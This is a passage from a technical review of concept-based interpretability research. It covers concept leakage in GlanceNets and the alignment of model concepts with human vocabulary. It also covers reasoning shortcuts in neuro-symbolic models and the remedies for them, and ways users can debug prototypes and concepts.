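The guarantee also covers only inputs on which the concepts are aligned. In the *GlanceNets* sprite experiment, the training sprites were all near the centre of the picture and the test sprites were not. Leakage was 80% for a concept bottleneck model and 98% for a network trained to disentangle its concepts. The later article attributes this to a failure of disentanglement on unfamiliar inputs. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means that good alignment on training data is weak evidence about leakage on other inputs.

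### GlanceNets

The network that leaked 98% was a GlanceNet without its safety check. A GlanceNet compresses each input into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Some of the numbers are concepts, which the model trains partly on concept labels and uses to predict the input's label. The rest help only with reconstruction, so the model can store details that have no human name in them rather than in the concepts.

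Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on three sets of images, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training examples. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons and had similar accuracy in 14. Their alignment was up to 15% better on the sprite images and almost 8% better on photographs of celebrities with full labels. Both methods did poorly when only 1% of the photographs had labels.

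The safety check rejects an input if its concepts lie too far from those of every known class or if the network reconstructs it badly. In the odd-or-even test, it rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and leakage fell from around 30% to about 2%. However, the researchers gave rejected images a random label, which automatically lowers measured leakage. The check stopped the model from using its concepts on images it didn't recognise, but it didn't make the concepts themselves any cleaner. This is sensible, but it achieves less than the paper's term "leak-proof" suggests.

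In 2023 the same researchers named two shortcomings of GlanceNets. The method aligns concepts with the factors that produced the data, when it should align them with a particular person's concepts. It also needs a moderate number of concept labels, and how to collect them from that person is an open problem. They suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few from the user, or asking the user only about the least aligned concepts. The second approach requires estimating alignment without full labels, and they leave that problem open too.

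One reason to align a network's concepts with its user's is that this can make the network easier to explain. Suppose an explainer has to translate the network's internal state into ten yes-or-no concepts without losing information. If the state and the concepts are related by an arbitrary reversible code, the explainer may need an example of every combination, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples. If the network is aligned, changing each concept once shows which internal quantity corresponds to it, so about ten interventions are enough. The larger number is a worst case, since real networks are usually regular enough for one combination to reveal something about others. The comparison also leaves out the labels needed to align the network.

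### What the researchers concede

Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding. A person who is inattentive, confused or overloaded can misread an explanation even if its concepts are perfectly aligned. Alignment also does not have to be perfect, since people communicate well without fully agreeing on what their words mean. It only needs to cover the concepts that appear in explanations, and perhaps only some of their values. For example, a model that judges whether apples are ripe may need to share the user's idea of red but not of blue.

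Alignment is also separate from faithfulness. An explainer can use "red" exactly as the user does and still wrongly attribute the prediction to redness. It can also describe the model's computation accurately in concepts that nobody understands.

Measuring alignment is harder than defining it. The measure used for GlanceNets checks whether a linear formula can recover each human concept from a small number of machine concepts, so it misses curved monotonic relationships. Most human concepts depend on one another, and no existing measure suits concepts that do. The 2023 article is theoretical and did not test whether people understand aligned models better.

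Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) agree that shared meaning is only part of what a user needs. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* lists it as one of four conditions for an interpretable model. The user must also be able to predict the model's output, the model should keep only the information the task requires, and its structure must be one the user can reason about. For example, a user who reasons only by adding up evidence can't predict a model that answers yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, even if she understands both concepts well. Barbiero and colleagues also write that concept bottleneck models ensure shared meaning by construction, which is hard to reconcile with the leakage experiments.

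### Should machines use human concepts at all?

Everything so far measures the model against a vocabulary that the person already has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this vocabulary is too small. They assume that people and machines sort the world into different concepts, and they expect the gap to widen as machines outperform people. They propose coining new words, some for human concepts that machines should learn and others for machine concepts that people should learn. A new word also guards against assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. When OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a network, for example, the familiar name made it easy to assume that the neuron tracked what people mean by sentiment.

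Hewitt and his co-authors' best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. In their own, more modest experiments, Hewitt and his co-authors added a new word to Gemma, an older open language model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. Gemma had never met their requests for long answers of a set length, but it often did when the prompt contained the new word. Another word was meant to capture what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. When prompts asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when prompts asked for extremely not good ones. These tests show that a new word can steer a model, but not that a person has learned what the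 word means.

Hewitt and colleagues' chess example points to a possible drawback of Teso's approach, though they take no position on which concepts a model may use for its predictions. A GlanceNet is meant to predict only from concepts that match human ones, so a chess program built that way could not use the ideas that the grandmasters had to learn. Still, coining new words is compatible with the definition of alignment. Once a grandmaster has adapted to the model by learning a new concept, that concept is part of her vocabulary, and the definition applies to it as to any other.

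A missing concept may also distort the ones a person has. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine somebody who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by her distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But travelling down towards the Earth's core shortens both, and she can't make sense of this without the concept of depth. The researchers call a hidden concept frustrating if its relationships with two known concepts contradict the relationship between those two. This happens when the sign of Z_rl differs from the sign of S_rj · S_lj, where Z_rl is the similarity between known concepts *r* and *l*, and the S terms are their similarities to hidden concept *j*. Depth is frustrating in this example because Z_rl is negative, but both S terms are also negative, so their product is positive.

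In simulations, a frustrating concept made concept bottleneck models less accurate and worse at learning the known concepts. Black-box models did equally well whether the hidden concept contradicted or reinforced the known ones. Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks, detecting sarcastic headlines and telling gulls from terns. For headlines, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the intensity of the sentiment. Adding the missing concept reduced frustration in both tasks, but the reductions were barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 for each). The researchers chose the missing concepts themselves, so the tests do not show that the method can find one nobody has thought of.

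This result is a reason not to treat a person's vocabulary as a fixed standard, because a model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts may match even the listed ones badly. Shared concepts can still be the goal, but the person has to notice and learn what is missing before the model can learn it too.

A person may not have settled concepts to match. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, start from a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The user imagines bold shapes and little text, while the AI produces bright colours and cartoons, which also fit the request. Drawing on cognitive science, the researchers argue that people construct such concepts for the task at hand from relevant attributes, preferred values, constraints and priorities. They propose that the user and the system repair a mismatch step by step. The user might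 point out that children will see the poster from across a hallway, suggest a children's museum as an example to follow, or rank readability above novelty. Either or both can revise their interpretation, and they stop when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task.

Marconato and colleagues accept that concepts vary between people and tasks, and that approximate agreement is often enough. They disagree with Subramonyam and colleagues about whether a person's concepts stay fixed. In the knob game, the person must already know what "size" means, whereas the poster's owner may work out what she means by "appealing" only after seeing the cartoons. But the repair framework, which is based on theory and worked examples, does not assume that the interpretation a system displays reflects its internal state. A user could agree with the system on "less text, bolder shapes" and get a better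 poster without learning whether any concept inside the model had changed.

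## Can users repair concepts that carry the wrong meaning?

Suppose a model must label a picture 1 when exactly one of two concepts, "red" and "car", is true, and 0 otherwise. A programmer has fixed this rule, and the model has to learn from labelled pictures what "red" and "car" look like. It could learn both the wrong way round:

| Picture | Correct concepts | Inverted concepts | Label in both cases |
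|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | red, car | not red, not a car | 0 |
| Red bicycle | red, not a car | not red, car | 1 |
| Grey car | not red, car | red, not a car | 1 |
| Grey bicycle | not red, not a car | red, car | 0 |

This is a reasoning shortcut, because the model predicts every label correctly even though it gets every concept wrong. The table already covers every combination of the two concepts, so adding more labelled pictures would only repeat its rows, and training would still not favour the correct concepts.

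The model's explanation of its label for the red bicycle would describe a car that isn't red. The rule turns those concepts into the label 1, so the logic is sound, but the description of the picture is false. A user will notice the error by comparing the explanation with the picture, but not by checking only the labels or the logic. The inverted concepts would still meet the definition of concept alignment, because a user who turned the knobs could name the first one "not red". In this case, though, the programmer had already set the names by writing them into the rule.

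Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give a more worrying example. A car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops every time. If an ambulance reuses those concepts with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. The researchers add that shortcuts do no harm if the model only needs to produce accurate labels on the original task.

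More data helps with some rules. Suppose the label is the sum of two handwritten digits and one network reads each digit separately. If it is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it may read 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, which also makes 9. Pairs of identical digits rule this out, because two copies of a digit *c* add up to 2*c*, and only reading the digit as *c* gives that sum. Under the "exactly one" rule, two zeros and two ones both give 0, so identical pairs don't show which reading is correct.

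### When the model also learns the rule

Most concept-based models must also learn how to combine their concepts, in a part called the inference layer. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (NeurIPS 2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues studied when training recovers both the concepts and this layer. They require each learned concept to match one true concept, but allow the concepts to be in a different order and their values to be reversibly relabelled, as long as the inference layer undoes these changes. Inverted concepts can pass this test because the concepts have no names until somebody assigns them.

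They prove that a model that fits the data as well as possible will recover both parts under these conditions:

- The input determines the true concepts, and the true concepts determine the label.
- No unintended pairing of a concept mapping with an inference rule gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data.
- The inference layer is less certain about a blend of two concept combinations with different labels than about the clearer of the two.

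The researchers tested several models on four tasks: adding two digits, deciding whether their sum is odd, classifying scenes of geometric objects by a logical formula, and choosing driving actions from dashcam images. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for a concept bottleneck model trained only on labels and for DeepProbLog, a program that starts with the correct rule.

| Task | Bottleneck: labels | Bottleneck: concepts | Bottleneck: inference layer | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts |
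|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Odd or even sum | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Geometric scenes | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Driving | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The addition task has no shortcuts, and both models learned the right concepts on it. On the next two tasks, they predicted labels well despite learning poor concepts, even when DeepProbLog had the rule. The result on the driving task is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because the predicted labels were often wrong too.

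A further test showed how this fails on new data. The researchers trained a bottleneck model to tell whether the sum of two digits was odd or even, but left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can fit such data by coding even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second from the first, which gives −1 on the missing pairs. The model's label score was 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on the missing ones. Full concept labels raised the score on the missing pairs to 0.40. Also training the inference layer directly on the true concepts raised it to 0.97, though the inference layer itself still scored only 0.69.

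Bortolotti and colleagues also tried the usual remedies on the odd-or-even and geometric tasks. Concept labels helped, but reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning (explained in the next table) did not improve the concepts or the inference layer, even when combined. Contrastive learning did, though, stop the model from merging different concepts into one. The tests used one kind of bottleneck model and artificial images, so they show that the remedies can fail together, but not how often they would in practice.

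### What the remedies cost

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the training objective and the range of functions the network can learn. Each remedy changes at least one of these. The table lists their remedies with the drawbacks and limits that Bortolotti and colleagues describe.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People mark which concepts are present | Expensive, and the inference layer can still be wrong |
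| Stricter rules | Fewer combinations of concepts give the same label | Somebody has to know further valid constraints |
| Several tasks | The same concepts must satisfy several rules | Suitable tasks are hard to collect |
| Separate processing | The network reads each object on its own | The input has to divide into objects |
| Reconstruction | The model must rebuild the input from its concepts | Impractical for large inputs |
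| Entropy maximisation | The model must spread its predictions across concepts | Cheaper than reconstruction but less targeted |
| Contrastive learning | Altered copies of an input must get the same concepts | Prevents merging but may leave the meanings wrong |

In the red car example, a second task could be to predict whether both concepts are true. This would rule out the inverted concepts, which describe a red car as neither red nor a car. The model could still confuse red bicycles with grey cars, since they have the same answer in both tasks. One labelled picture of each would prevent this, as long as the model gives similar pictures the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues conclude that how to fix such problems effectively without a lot of labelling is still an open question.

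### Correcting concepts instead of pixels

A user could supply the missing information by inspecting the concepts. In 2021 Bontempelli and co-authors, including Teso, separated faults in a model's concepts from faults in how it combines them, though they ran no experiments. With this distinction, the user can tell what to correct. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, gives the example of a living room that a model labels "bedroom". The model may have detected a bed that isn't there, or it may have detected everything correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion.

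Also in 2021, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting described a case in which correcting pixels fails. They defined classes of scenes by the shapes and sizes of objects, but in one class the large cube was always grey in the training images. The cube and its colour occupy the same pixels, so telling the model to look at the cube changes nothing. Telling it to ignore the colour worked, and their method turns such feedback into logical constraints on the model's concepts. However, Bontempelli and colleagues later pointed out that the method needs a fixed list of concepts from the start.

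Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, removed that requirement. A part-prototype network learns small image parts, such as a wing or a beak, and classifies a new image by how strongly its patches resemble them. These prototypes have no names, but the network can show the training images that each came from. The researchers' method, ProtoPDebug, shows the user the images that activate each prototype most. She can reject a part that looks like a shortcut, which takes a click in a suitable interface, or mark a good one to keep. ProtoPDebug stores the cut-out image part and trains the network again with two added losses:

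L_forget = (1/v) Σ_y max act(p, f)

L_remember = −(1/v) Σ_y min act(p, r)

Here v is the number of classes, p is a prototype of class *y*, f is a part the user rejected for that class, r is a part she wants to keep, and act measures how similar a prototype is to a part. Training pushes the prototype closest to a rejected part (the maximum) away from it, and pulls the prototype least similar to a part worth keeping (the minimum) closer. Because the rejected parts stay in the loss, it continues to discourage the network from learning them again. This serves the principle that a system should always honour feedback, one of several that Teso and colleagues take from earlier work on explanatory debugging.

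The first experiment used photographs of five bird species, with a coloured square added to the training images of three. After three corrections, one per square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained without the squares. A competing method that learns from pixel masks did not improve with masks on three images, and it still performed worse than ProtoPDebug with masks on every training image. Rejecting one part can replace many masks because a blue square is irrelevant wherever it appears.

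Natural shortcuts took more work to correct. The network tended to recognise five species by their backgrounds, and when the user rejected one shortcut, it sometimes learned another, such as a chain instead of tree branches. After two rounds of corrections, the user accepted every prototype. Average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of prototype activation on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.88. The conference version of the paper (ICLR 2023) added an online experiment in which laypeople gave useful feedback.

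F1 for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54. That is a large gain but still a poor result. If the score refers to the positive class, a program that called every test image positive would get 0.51, because 597 of the 1,744 images were positive.

### Errors that a click cannot reach

Rejecting a part works when the model relies on a shortcut that should never count, such as a coloured square. But if a model confuses pedestrians with red lights, the user has nothing to reject, because both are good reasons to stop. The user needs to correct the names instead. Bontempelli and colleagues did not test ProtoPDebug on reasoning shortcuts of this kind.

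As with CAIPI, the user can correct only the faults she notices, and she may not know that a mark on an X-ray comes from one hospital's equipment. ProtoPDebug stops when she finds no more shortcuts, though some may remain.

Even a sensible-looking prototype can mislead a user. Hoffmann and co-authors showed in 2021 that two image parts can be close in a part-prototype network's internal representation without looking alike to a person. Carefully designed noise or traces of JPEG compression could make a prototype match a region with no clear connection to it. A user who rejects the displayed part may therefore not remove whatever the network is responding to.

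*Personalized Interpretability* (2025), by a group that includes Bontempelli and Teso, addresses prototypes that mix several features, such as a bird's head and its wings. Its method, YoursProtoP, lets a user say which parts belong together, then splits or adapts the prototypes to match. The researchers tested it on artificial birds and, in a user study, on photographs of birds, cars and pets. They report more consistent concepts without a loss of accuracy. The method goes further than ProtoPDebug in fitting concepts to a particular person, but a prototype can be consistent and still represent a shortcut.

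### Concept labels from large models

Since labels from people are expensive, many researchers now get them from large models trained on images and text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Teso and co-authors compared several systems that use such labels on a range of measures of concept quality. They found that the large models' labels could differ considerably from those of experts, depending on the task, and that systems that predicted concepts accurately did not reliably do well on other measures.

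Bortolotti and colleagues warn that wrong labels may pass on a large model's biases and create new shortcuts. Knab and colleagues make the related point that this approach may simply replace the need for annotations with the need for a large model whose concepts are already aligned. Such labels are still a useful starting point, but somebody has to check them against what the intended user means.

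### Tying concepts to examples

Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia try to get more out of a few human labels in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a different paper from the one by Ross and his co-authors. Their network turns labelled examples of each concept into a prototype and classifies new inputs by their distance from the prototypes. Training on the rule then moves similar inputs together, so one labelled example can influence many unlabelled ones. Their theoretical result assumes that all inputs with the same concept end up nearest the same prototype.

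With one labelled image per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on a digit-addition task with limited training pairs, and from 0.25 to 0.94 on a task with coloured shapes. The prototypes mattered for the digits, since pretraining an ordinary network on the same labelled images and altered copies of them gave only 0.55. That baseline reached 0.91 for the shapes, so the labels account for nearly all of the gain there. The score on the shape task fell to 0.65 when one concept had no example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

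These successes don't contradict the failures that Bortolotti and colleagues found, because here the model had the correct rule and some concept labels. Real images were also much harder. With 126 annotated driving images, concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and results varied widely between runs. The network merged far fewer concepts, but it still got most concepts wrong.

Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, give users more ways to repair a concept. Their model has a table that pairs each prototype image with the concepts it stands for. "Red" then means that part of the picture resembles one of the images listed as red. A user can delete a prototype, add one or change its concepts. A model that confuses pedestrians with red lights needs the concepts changed.

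In one test, the researchers trained the model on coloured digits with partly wrong concept labels. Deleting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Before any edits, the model was about as accurate as a concept bottleneck model on clean digits and birds, but its concept accuracy on celebrity faces was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the bottleneck model.

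The model needs concept labels for training and, on most tasks, a way to cut images into parts. More prototypes make it more accurate but give the user more to check. For birds, the researchers used whole images, so a prototype labelled with a wing colour does not show that the model uses the wing. Hoffmann's objection may also apply, because a neural network still matches each input to a prototype. The table shows what each prototype looks like, but not why the network matched a new picture to it.

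These experiments measure what happens after someone has found the right prototype to edit. Knab and colleagues report that user studies are scarce in research on concept bottleneck models and often test only whether the concept names make sense. Researchers often simulate the user in debugging experiments and have no standard way to measure whether a concept responds to what its name describes.
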